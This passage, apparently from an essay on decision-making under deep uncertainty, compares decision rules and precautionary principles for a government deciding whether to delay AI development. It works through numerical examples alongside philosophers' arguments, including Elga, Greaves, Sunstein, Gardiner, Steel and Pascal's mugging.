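Gilboa and Marinacci acknowledge that many people find the rule "almost paranoid", because the decision-maker seems to assume that nature will choose the probabilities out of spite. They reply that *C* need not contain every probability the evidence allows. A bolder person can use a smaller set, so the set reflects both what she knows and how much she dislikes not knowing. That makes the rule less extreme, but the public then can't tell from a government's choice whether the government was well informed or bold.

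In the worked example, only the highest estimate in the set affects the decision under this rule. The government delays whenever that estimate is above 2%, even if the sceptics lower theirs to one in a billion.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "subjectively rational" if it follows this rule and has the higher minimum. The paper's stricter standard, "objectively rational", requires a choice to do at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set. In the example, delay is subjectively rational and neither option is objectively rational. A government that acted only when every estimate favoured the same option would need a default for all other cases. In the economist Truman Bewley's version of this approach, the default is the status quo. An AI system would then be released if the law lets developers release systems unless someone stops them, and delayed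 if the law requires a licence.

### A weight on the worst case

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between pessimism and optimism. Applied to a set of probabilities, it gives a weight *h* to an option's worst expected result and the remaining weight to its best:

V(f) = h × (worst expected utility) + (1 − h) × (best expected utility)

When *h* is 100%, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. In the worked example, the weighted loss is 1 + 249*h* for proceeding and 10.5 + 124.5*h* for delay, so even a strongly optimistic government would delay if its *h* is above about 7.6%.

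Nobody has a good account of how to choose *h*. A minister could defend a value as an open statement of how cautious the government intends to be, which at least lets voters object. But Gilboa and Marinacci report that the weighting rule has been surprisingly hard to derive from plausible conditions on choice. One attempt turned out to allow only weights of 0% and 100% in problems with a finite number of states.

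Delay would also be worthwhile under an arithmetic mean if the concerned experts had a weight of 7.6%. The two weights match only because both options do worst on the concerned experts' view. If one option did worst on the sceptics' view, a pessimistic weight would no longer be equivalent to trusting one camp more.

### The smallest maximum regret

In 1951 Savage proposed comparing each option with what the decision-maker could have achieved by knowing the truth. The regret of an option is the difference between its result and the result of the option that would have been best. If *w(c, s)* is the welfare that option *c* produces in state *s*, the rule is to choose the *c* that gives

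min over c of max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)]

where *d* runs over all the available options. If the sceptics are right, the best option is to proceed, and a government that delayed would lose 10.5 units instead of 1, a regret of 9.5. If the concerned experts are right, a government that proceeded would lose 250 instead of 135, a regret of 115. The largest possible regret is therefore 9.5 for delay and 115 for proceeding, so the government delays.

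Manski points out that the rule treats false negatives and false positives alike. He has shown that when a decision depends on a test or a sample, the regret in each state equals the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the resulting loss. A government that uses the rule therefore weighs each kind of error by how likely it is and how much loss it would cause.

Climate economists have used the rule for a similar problem. Several dozen groups run their own climate models, and nobody has found a reliable way to tell which is best. Manski and two colleagues treated each credible model as possibly correct and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes the approach as less conservative than planning for the worst case.

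Manski also shows that minimax regret can favour splitting a decision. A health planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better may do best to give each to part of the population, which limits the loss from either mistake. Under the same formula, the government would hold back about 92% of AI projects and license the rest, cutting the maximum regret from 9.5 to about 8.8. But the medical argument assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect the others, whereas a catastrophe caused by a licensed project would kill people even if the government had held back the rest.

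### Disliking ambiguity by degrees

Some people dislike ambiguity without wanting to plan entirely for the worst case. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, describe such a person with the formula

V(f) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)])

Here *μ(P)* is the person's credence that *P* is the right set of odds. The function *φ* rises more and more slowly, so an improvement in a bad expected result counts for more than an equal improvement in a good one. If *φ* were a straight line, the formula would reduce to expected utility with the arithmetic mean. A very sharply curved *φ* gives almost the same choices as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

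Suppose the government thinks there is a 5% chance that the concerned experts are right. A plain average gives expected losses of 13.5 for proceeding and 16.7 for delay, so the government would proceed. Now let *φ(x)* = −e^(−ax)/a, a common choice, with the degree of ambiguity aversion *a* set at 0.01. Proceeding becomes as bad as a sure loss of 45 units, and delay as bad as a sure loss of 22, so the government delays. With this much ambiguity aversion, it would delay if it thought the chance that the concerned experts are right was above 1.2%, compared with 7.6% if it had none.

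Klibanoff and colleagues' model separates what people believe (*μ*) from how they feel about not knowing (*φ*). In principle, analysts could supply *μ* and ministers could choose *φ*. But specifying *μ* requires a precise credence in each group of experts, which the government said it did not have.

### Why planning for the worst outcome favours proceeding

The statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule has a very similar name but gives the opposite result. It ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of proceeding is a catastrophe, which costs 1,000. The worst outcome of delay is a catastrophe after the government has already spent 10 on the delay, which costs 1,010 in total. A government that follows this extremely cautious rule will therefore proceed.

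Wald's rule judges each option only by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. If a catastrophe costs 1,000 units, the rule would reject even a safety measure that cost 1 unit and removed 99.9% of the danger, since a catastrophe would still be possible and the total loss would then be 1,001. But it would approve spending 999 units to remove the last trillionth of the danger, because the worst possible loss would then be 999. Savage thought the rule absurdly pessimistic, and complained that it could lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence.

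Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses the worst case from a set of probabilities, but it still uses probabilities to judge what an option achieves, even if the set contains every chance of catastrophe from 0% to 100%. If catastrophe were certain without a delay, proceeding would have an expected loss of 1,000 and delay an expected loss of 510, because delay would still halve the chance. That halving is the one thing the two groups of experts agree on, and Wald's rule ignores it. To get Wald's result from Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the government would also have to allow for the possibility that delay achieves nothing.

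Minimax regret does better than maximin even when the government compares outcomes without using probabilities. Delaying has a regret of 10 if a catastrophe would happen either way or not at all. Proceeding has a regret of 990 if the catastrophe would happen only without the delay. The government therefore delays, because delaying has the smaller maximum regret, provided it has thought of all the cases.

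| Rule | Figure for proceeding | Figure for delay | Choice | When the choice would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, arithmetic mean | 125.5 | 72.8 | Delay | Sceptics get over 92% of the weight |
| Expected loss, geometric mean of odds | 17.9 | 19.0 | Proceed | Concerned experts get about 52% of the weight |
| Worst expected loss | 250 | 135 | Delay | Highest estimate is below 2% |
| Hurwicz, weight of 50% | 125.5 | 72.8 | Delay | Weight on the worst case is below 7.6% |
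| Maximum regret | 115 | 9.5 | Delay | Highest estimate is below 3.9% |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, 5% credence in the concerned experts | 45 | 22.2 | Delay | That credence is below 1.2% |
| Worst outcome (Wald) | 1,000 | 1,010 | Proceed | Delay is free, or makes catastrophe impossible |

### Who belongs in the set

The rules that use the worst case are very sensitive to who supplies the estimates. Suppose delay itself caused a loss of 200 units instead of 10. With the original two groups, the highest expected loss would be 250 for proceeding and 325 for delay, so a government using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would proceed. If it then added one expert who was almost certain of catastrophe, as Eliezer Yudkowsky is, the figures would become about 1,000 and 700, and it would delay. Minimax regret would also switch from proceeding to delay. A campaigner could therefore change the decision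 by getting one suitable person onto the panel.

Including everyone's estimate doesn't solve the problem. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that, in some cases, a person whose credence covers everything from 0 to 1 cannot learn from experience. This can happen with the safety test discussed earlier, which multiplies everyone's odds of catastrophe by ten. Each estimate between 0 and 1 rises, but lower estimates rise to take its place, so the set still runs from 0 to 1. A government with such a set would be no more worried after the test than before.

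Another option is to use evidence to choose which experts' estimates to keep. Gilboa and Marinacci describe two ways to update a set of probabilities. One updates every expert's estimate and keeps them all, however badly they predicted the evidence. The other keeps only the experts who had thought the evidence most likely. The concerned experts would have thought the alarming test result about 3.2 times as likely as the sceptics did, so under the second method that single result would remove the sceptics and leave an estimate of 77%. A reassuring result could remove the concerned experts just as abruptly. Gilboa and Marinacci regard both methods as extreme.

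Another option is to include doubtful estimates but reduce their influence. In a family of rules called variational preferences, the decision-maker adds a penalty to the expected utility under each less credible probability, then looks for the lowest result. In the worked example, the government could start from the sceptics' estimate and subtract a penalty from the losses that the concerned experts predict. It would still delay unless the penalty were above 239.5 units, almost all of the 250-unit loss those experts expect from proceeding. This avoids having to either fully include or exclude each estimate, but somebody has to set the penalties.

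### How an unchosen option changes regret

Regret depends on which options are being compared, including ones that nobody would choose. Suppose a minister proposes a third option, abolishing the existing safety rules. This would bring an extra 200 units of benefits but triple the chance of catastrophe, to 0.3% according to the sceptics and 75% according to the concerned experts.

| Option | Loss, sceptics right | Loss, concerned experts right | Regret, sceptics right | Regret, concerned experts right |
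|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1 | 250 | 198 | 115 |
| Delay | 10.5 | 135 | 207.5 | 0 |
| Abolish safety rules | −197 | 550 | 0 | 415 |

The new proposal has by far the largest maximum regret, so the government rejects it. But including it changes the choice between the other two. The maximum regret is now 207.5 for delaying and 198 for proceeding, so the government proceeds. An industry lobbyist could exploit this by suggesting a reckless policy that has no chance of being adopted.

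A defender of the decision rule might reply that regret measures missed opportunities, so it should depend on which opportunities were available. If abolishing the rules really would bring 200 units of benefits with little danger, a government that delays has given up more than it thought. That describes regret fairly, but it is a poor reason to switch from delay to proceeding, because the government would forgo the 200 units either way. Excluding illegal or unacceptable options would prevent the worst manipulation, but ministers would have to agree on what is acceptable before they could apply the decision rule.

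The difficulty grows when a government decides repeatedly. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2016) note that it is unclear whether the menu should still include options people have already passed up. They give conditions that guarantee a form of consistency over time if those options stay. A government that failed to delay last year would then have to keep comparing its choices with a delay it can no longer have.

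### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga has a more general objection to acting on a range of probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers her two bets in quick succession, and she knows in advance that both are coming:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
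- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single credence in rain will accept at least one of them, because A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%. For someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet is attractive at one end of the range and unattractive at the other, and many decision rules would allow her to refuse each one. If she refuses both, she gives up a certain $5. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person who cares only about money would do this, and concludes that perfect rationality requires a single precise credence.

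This would not require the experts to agree. Elga allows that two people with the same evidence might reasonably have different credences, as long as each person's credence is precise. He objects to a person or government refusing to settle on any number.

Elga considers several ways to defend having a range of credences. The person could bet as if her credence were the midpoint, 45%, but if the evidence is too vague to justify a precise credence, it seems odd that it would justify a precise price for every bet. The same criticism applies to minimax regret in the worked example, where the rule gives the same advice as using the midpoint of the experts' estimates, 12.55%. Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she then accepts Bet B. But then her opinion about the weather would change because of something unrelated to the weather, as if choosing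 to wear a raincoat made her more confident of rain.

Two further proposals would leave her credence unchanged. She could plan to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A, or she could count refusing both bets as irrational, although refusing either one alone is permissible. Elga replies that once she has refused Bet A, Bet B offers her the same money as it would if she had never been offered Bet A. If money is all she cares about, having refused Bet A shouldn't affect whether she may refuse Bet B.

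Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that these assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that a person with imprecise credences can make a reasonable series of decisions. Chandler also argues, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga has not established his case.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is less vulnerable to the objection than Elga first suggested. His paper included it among the rules that can allow a person to refuse both bets, but *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) lists a passage about a closely related worst-case rule among the paper's mistakes. Someone who uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and thinks ahead will accept both bets and keep the $5. On its own, Bet A has a worst expected result of −$5 and Bet B one of −$7.50, so she knows that if she refuses A, she will also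 refuse B and end with nothing. If she accepts A, adding B gives her a certain $5.

A government could still make this mistake if different departments handled the two bets. One ministry might reject an investment that pays off only if AI turns out to be safe, while another rejects a protective measure that helps only if AI turns out to be unsafe, even though adopting both would bring a net benefit in either case. Judging such proposals together is an easy precaution that does not require an agreed probability.

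### Refusing free information

People who dislike ambiguity can also make plans that they later want to abandon. Suppose a ball is drawn from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A player bets $100 on "black or yellow", which has a known two-in-three chance of winning. Someone then looks at the ball and offers to tell her whether it is yellow. If it is not, she is allowed to switch her bet from black to red.

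Suppose she uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and learns that the ball is not yellow. The chance of red is now at least one in three, while the chance of black could be zero, so she switches to red. This amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which she had rejected because its chance of winning could be as low as one in three. Before anyone looks at the ball, her guaranteed expected winnings are about $67 if she will hear nothing and $33 if she will be told whether it is yellow and act on that, so she would pay not to be told.

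Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that most economists would find such behaviour absurd or irrational. They also show that ambiguity aversion can make people consider sunk costs. They suggest that if treating Ellsberg's choices as rational has these consequences, the choices may have been a mistake.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the apparent oddities come from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The player's reluctance to listen makes more sense if she expects her later self to undo a good plan. She could solve the problem by binding herself to her original bet, and a government can sometimes bind itself to a plan by passing a law. The problem can also be partly solved for Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which gives consistent plans if the set of probabilities has a suitable form and people know the order in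 which information will arrive.

It would be dangerous for a government to refuse free safety tests, so this objection deserves more weight in AI policy than in a game with an urn. It does not apply to the worked example as it stands, because both options have their highest expected loss on the concerned experts' view. A government using the rule therefore acts as if 25% were its only estimate, and someone with a single probability estimate has no reason to avoid free information. The objection would begin to apply if the government added options whose expected loss was highest on the sceptics' view.

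### When delay might help or harm

So far, everyone in the example has agreed that delay reduces the danger, but suppose they now disagree. On one theory, the chance of catastrophe is 25% if the government proceeds and 12.5% if it delays, because researchers use the time to make the system safer. On the other, these figures are reversed, because delay lets careless rivals take the lead.

| Option | Expected loss if delay helps | Expected loss if delay harms |
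|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 250 | 125 |
| Delay | 135 | 260 |

Proceeding has a worst expected loss of 250 and a maximum regret of 115, compared with 260 and 135 for delay. Both rules now lead the government to proceed, but only because delay adds 10 units of loss. Without those 10 units, the two options would have the same worst expected loss and maximum regret. The options are equally ambiguous, so disliking ambiguity gives the government no reason to prefer either.

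The earlier comparison of regret across outcomes changes in the same way when we add the case in which a catastrophe happens only if the government delays. The maximum regret for delay becomes 1,010, while the maximum for proceeding is still 990, so delay loses its advantage however unlikely the added case is.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes this kind of doubt from a less troubling one. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds and may change which children they conceive, with enormous effects over the centuries. But not helping her could have effects just as large, and there is no reason to expect one choice to turn out better than the other, so these long-run effects cancel in expectation. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it need not worry anyone.

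Complex cluelessness arises when people have specific reasons to expect good effects and different reasons to expect bad ones, with no agreed way to weigh them. Because the reasons differ, people can't assume that the good and bad effects are equally likely. Hilary Greaves gives the example of a charity that saves children's lives but may also affect population size or governments' willingness to provide healthcare. The dispute over delaying AI development has the same form, since arguments about how quickly safety research progresses have little in common with arguments about how rivals would behave.

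Greaves represents complex cluelessness as a set of probabilities that disagree about which option is better, and considers three accounts of what someone in that position may do:

- On the liberal account, an option is permissible unless another is better under every probability in the set, so the government may either proceed or delay.
- On the restrictive account, an option is permissible only if no other is better under any probability in the set, so the government may do neither.
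- On the supervaluational account, an option is definitely permissible or impermissible only when all the probabilities agree, so there is no settled answer about either one.

She finds the supervaluational account the most promising explanation of why these decisions feel uncomfortable. Choosing between two permissible options should be no more troubling than choosing between two equally good meals. If no option is permissible, the government faces a dilemma, but it could still pick arbitrarily. On the supervaluational account, it is unsettled which options are permissible, so the government is left wanting guidance that does not exist.

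A sceptic can say that the government should simply settle on a credence, calculate the expected results and stop worrying. Greaves allows that this may be right. According to *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejected this reply as naive because he thinks nobody can reasonably reduce such varied considerations to one number. Elga's argument therefore has consequences well beyond betting. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum shares his paper under its original title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, and dismisses one argument for cluelessness about altruistic action because it depends on imprecise credences.

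Greaves also points out that governments face the same problem when they decide whether to go to war or raise taxes for schools, and people face it when they choose a career. Most use their judgement, accept that it is partly arbitrary, and still decide. A government that cannot tell whether delay would help has little to gain from a more cautious rule. It would gain more by finding out whether its rivals would stop too.

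## How plausible a catastrophe must be to justify precaution

Environmental regulators often face dangers whose probability is disputed, and many rely on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify protection before anyone has proved the harm. The principle owes much to cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that the material caused lung disease and got it too late to prevent much of the damage. If a catastrophe killed everyone, proof would come too late to be of any use.

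### Harm, evidence and remedy

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions of the principle combine a harm, some uncertainty about it, and an action. The economist Alan Randall puts these into a template: if the evidence for a threat is stronger than E, and the threat is more serious than T, the remedy should be stronger than R. The template can't guide a decision until someone sets E, T and R, and the two best-known versions of the principle set them differently. A United Nations conference adopted one in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, and about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the other at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, in 1998.

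| Element | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty is enough | Some causes and effects may be unproven, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
| Remedy | States may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Somebody should take precautionary measures, after an open and democratic process that considers all the alternatives |

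Under the Rio wording, the government in the worked example could not refuse to delay merely because its experts disagree, but it would still have to decide whether delay was cost-effective. If "cost-effective" means worth its cost, the answer depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is above 2%, which is what the experts disagree about.

The Wingspread wording matters more in the example, because it makes the developer show that the system is safe. According to the encyclopedia, the developer would only have to meet a set standard, though critics sometimes take the wording to require proof beyond all doubt. Suppose the standard is a chance of catastrophe below 2%. Neither side can prove its estimate, so the government would delay if the developer had to prove safety and proceed if opponents had to prove danger. A firm that can sell a product until somebody proves it harmful has a reason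 not to research the product's dangers. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends putting the burden on firms partly because it makes them do this research.

### Why a strong principle forbids every option

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he accepts weak versions like Rio's as truisms, but considers them useful because nearly a fifth of Americans had agreed in a survey that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a problem. He rejects a strong version, which calls for regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that every option, including doing nothing, carries some such risk, so this version forbids them all.

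This objection applies well to AI. A powerful new system might kill billions of people, so the strong principle forbids building it. But if Bostrom is right about the cures it could bring, many people would die without it, so the principle forbids giving it up too. It also forbids a temporary delay, because a less careful rival might take the lead. The evidence for each danger is speculative, but speculative evidence is enough for the strong principle to apply.

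The encyclopedia describes a rule formulated by the philosopher Martin Peterson that has the same problem in the worked example. The rule excludes any option with some chance, however small, of an outcome below a fixed level. If a catastrophe is below that level, the government must reject both proceeding and delaying, because delaying only halves the danger.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they give more weight to deaths a new technology causes than to deaths it would have prevented. This could make them too cautious about AI. But he also says that people judge dangers by the examples that come to mind. Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so people might just as easily be too relaxed.

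Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that requiring a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies does not remove the contradiction whenever the dangers of the precaution also meet that requirement. A government could set the level high enough to exclude the argument about careless rivals, but that might also exclude the argument that AI is dangerous, since both depend on reasoning about events that have never happened.

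### Gardiner's four conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to cases in which it is reasonable to concentrate on the worst outcome. In one of his examples, option A will bring either $100 or a bullet, and option B will bring either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the probabilities would sensibly choose B. Gardiner adapts conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, and recommends the option with the best worst case when all of these hold:

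- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

AI most clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, because few people would call extinction acceptable, even if some would accept a small chance of it.

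Whether AI meets the condition that a danger be realistic depends on the standard. Hopster notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls this condition the "anti-paranoia requirement". Under a standard from David Resnik, described in the encyclopedia, a threat is plausible if scientific arguments, such as analogies or precedents, support it, even if it is very unlikely. AI probably meets this standard, because Carlsmith's chain of steps describes how a catastrophe could happen and some of the field's leading researchers take the danger seriously. A critic who requires a closely similar past case will say that AI fails.

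The lack of reliable probabilities is also partly disputed. In a later article, *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% for the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. But he thinks regulators can usually put some limits on a probability. If the government is confident the chance lies between 0.1% and 25%, it knows more than the person choosing between A and B, and it would be wasteful to ignore that knowledge.

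The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Stopping AI, however, might mean giving up large improvements in health and income. In Jones's calculations, people who are already comfortable may care little about extra consumption but still care about living longer.

On Steel's reading, the condition also requires the precaution to guarantee that the catastrophe will not happen. Delay in the worked example doesn't do this, and its worst outcome is 10 units worse than that of proceeding, so Gardiner's principle gives the government no reason to delay. A permanent worldwide ban might provide the guarantee if governments could enforce it perfectly, but it would sacrifice far more of the benefits. Measures strong enough to guarantee safety are therefore likely to fail the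 condition about gains. An article in Lawfare describes AI as a prime example of a technology that warrants planning around the worst case, but that conclusion depends on regulation improving the worst case.

Steel and Sunstein both complain that Gardiner's principle covers only easy cases. If a precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe and requires almost no sacrifice, nearly every decision rule recommends it. Peterson raises a more technical objection. He has proved that some precautionary rules conflict with other requirements of rational choice. Defenders replied that his results did not apply under deep uncertainty, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to such cases.

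Even so, Sunstein's later position is close to Gardiner's. He asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much society loses by avoiding the worse one. Banning a technology that might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million would avoid the worst case, but it would be silly if society could easily bear the loss. He also warns that a society that spends heavily on every catastrophe of unknown probability may have nothing left for dangers that are nearly certain. But he considers strong protection reasonable when a genuine catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples of such cases.

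### Steel's test of consistency

Steel keeps the principle general but restricts the remedies it can justify. His version has three parts. Uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. Each application must specify the harm, the level of evidence and the precaution. And the precaution must be proportionate, which for Steel involves two tests:

- Consistency: the version of the principle that justifies the precaution must not also recommend against it.
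- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the first test, the government should prefer the less costly.

The first test addresses Sunstein's objection. Suppose the government adopts the rule "reject any option that credible experts give more than a 1% chance of catastrophe". The concerned experts put the chance at 12.5% even with a delay, so this rule excludes both delaying and proceeding. A different rule would allow delay: "if credible experts think an activity would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, choose an option that would not". Delay passes in the original example because everyone agrees that it lowers the danger. But if there is equally credible evidence that delay would help careless rivals and raise the danger by that much, the second rule also excludes it.

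This makes consistency the disputed condition for AI. An indefinite pause might fail it, because there are serious arguments that a pause would move development to more dangerous places. Compulsory safety testing by outsiders is more likely to meet it, since it is harder to see how a short test could cause a catastrophe. If testing also halved the danger at a cost of 3 units instead of 10, it would be preferable to delay on efficiency grounds. Steel adds that comparing costs must not become an excuse for postponing action endlessly.

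Steel's proposal still leaves the government to choose a safety target. According to the encyclopedia, he would start from that target and then look for the least demanding level of evidence that gives consistent advice. He has shown how a precautionary principle can avoid contradicting itself, but neither test limits what a precaution may cost, unless the principle counts that cost among the harms it covers. A government using the principle could therefore still spend too much on safety.

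### Pascal's mugging

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to acceptable risk. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Price treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

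In the worked example, the action threshold would fall from 2% to one in 10 million only if the loss from a catastrophe were 200 million units instead of 1,000. Someone who counts all future generations might put the loss that high. But by the same reasoning, any probability above zero can justify a precaution if the possible loss is large enough.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns this into a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. An unarmed mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will do so. The mugger therefore offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can now expect 100 happy days in return for the one he gives up, and because he always maximises expected happiness, he hands over the wallet.

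If Pascal had given a lower probability, the mugger could have made a bigger promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in the 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, points out that a few symbols can express an enormous number. In one notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion levels. The bigger promise is hardly more complicated, so it is hard to justify a probability that shrinks as fast as the reward grows.

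*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) offers a "many muggers" reply, modelled on an old objection to Pascal's argument for believing in God. Just as one god might reward belief and another might punish it, some other being might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. The reply works only if the opposite possibilities roughly cancel out. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes this harder to assume by replacing magic with realistic facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

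Another reply is to put an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Beyond some point, bigger promises from the mugger then add no value, but neither does saving more real lives. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a choice between recklessness and timidity. A reckless person will accept ever smaller chances of success if the prize grows enough, and so prefers the tiniest chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward for certain. A timid person at some point refuses even a slightly lower chance of success, however much larger the prize. They find serious problems with recklessness, but they don't think timidity is an easy solution.

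### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) identifies a problem in ordinary economic analysis similar to the one that a stranger's promise poses for Pascal. People have to infer the probability of extreme events from limited experience that includes few or none of them. Weitzman shows that the resulting uncertainty tends to produce a "fat tail", in which the probabilities of worse and worse outcomes fall more slowly than exponentially.

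A simple case shows how the expected loss can become infinite. Let future consumption be e^(−y) times today's, so that a larger *y* means a deeper collapse. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, the loss of well-being grows in proportion to e^y. With *f(y)* as the probability density of each collapse, the expected loss is proportional to

∫ e^y f(y) dy

Suppose the density *f(y)* has a fat tail and falls in proportion to 1/y⁴. When *y* rises from 10 to 20, the density becomes 16 times smaller, but the loss becomes about 22,000 times larger. Their product keeps growing as *y* increases, so the integral is infinite. Under a bell curve, which has a thin tail, the density eventually falls much faster than the loss grows, so the integral is finite. In Weitzman's dismal theorem, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption becomes infinite in the same way. Taken literally,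 the theorem would justify giving up almost everything today for slightly more protection.

The climate economist Nordhaus (2010) stresses that the theorem needs both fat tails and strong risk aversion. The calculation also includes levels of poverty that people would die long before reaching. When *y* is 10, for example, they consume about 1/22,000 of what they do today. Weitzman avoids an infinite result by limiting the loss, much as safety regulators put a finite value on a life. The advice then depends heavily on the limit he chooses, which may matter more than the discount rate.

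The worked example already has such a limit, because it sets the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000 units. The expected loss from AI in the example is therefore finite, but the theorem shows why the government should examine the 1,000-unit figure carefully.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Both problems would disappear if people could ignore probabilities below some cutoff. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that there may be a principled reason to do so, because such probabilities violate an assumption behind expected utility theory. The paper concedes, however, that the exact cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary.

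A cutoff also lets people get a large risk ignored by dividing it into smaller ones. Suppose a government ignores any chance of catastrophe below 0.1%, and developers release 500 systems, each with an independent 0.09% chance of causing one. The government would ignore every release, although the combined chance of catastrophe would be 36%. It could add the risks together, but then it would need a rule for which risks to combine. A government using a cutoff would also see no benefit in removing a risk just below it, even if doing so were free.

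Most published estimates of AI risk are too high for the problem of tiny probabilities to matter. The sceptical experts' 0.1% is 10 trillion times the probability in Pascal's mugging and 10,000 times Price's aviation limit. Price also thinks Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Critics can still argue that the estimates are baseless, but that is an objection to the evidence, not to the size of the probabilities.

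Pascal's mugging could still be a problem for measures that barely reduce the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and a new reporting rule removes a millionth of that risk, the rule lowers the chance by one in a billion. In the worked example, delay lowers the chance by one in 2,000 even on the sceptics' view, so a government considering delay cannot dismiss the danger as a Pascal's mugging.

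### When the safety argument may be wrong

A developer might try to settle the matter by calculating that its system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a government should not simply adopt such a figure. The calculation gives the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. Let *X* be the catastrophe, *A* a sound argument and *¬A* a flawed one. Then

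P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion, but the reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is flawed. The second part of the formula is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

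The chance that the report's argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of their statistical results, though most were small. The theory or the model can also be wrong. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction.

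An error could mean that the risk is higher or lower than the report's figure, but Ord and colleagues argue that it can't be much lower when the figure is already close to zero. For the same reason, allowing for error should lower an estimate close to 100%, such as Yudkowsky's.

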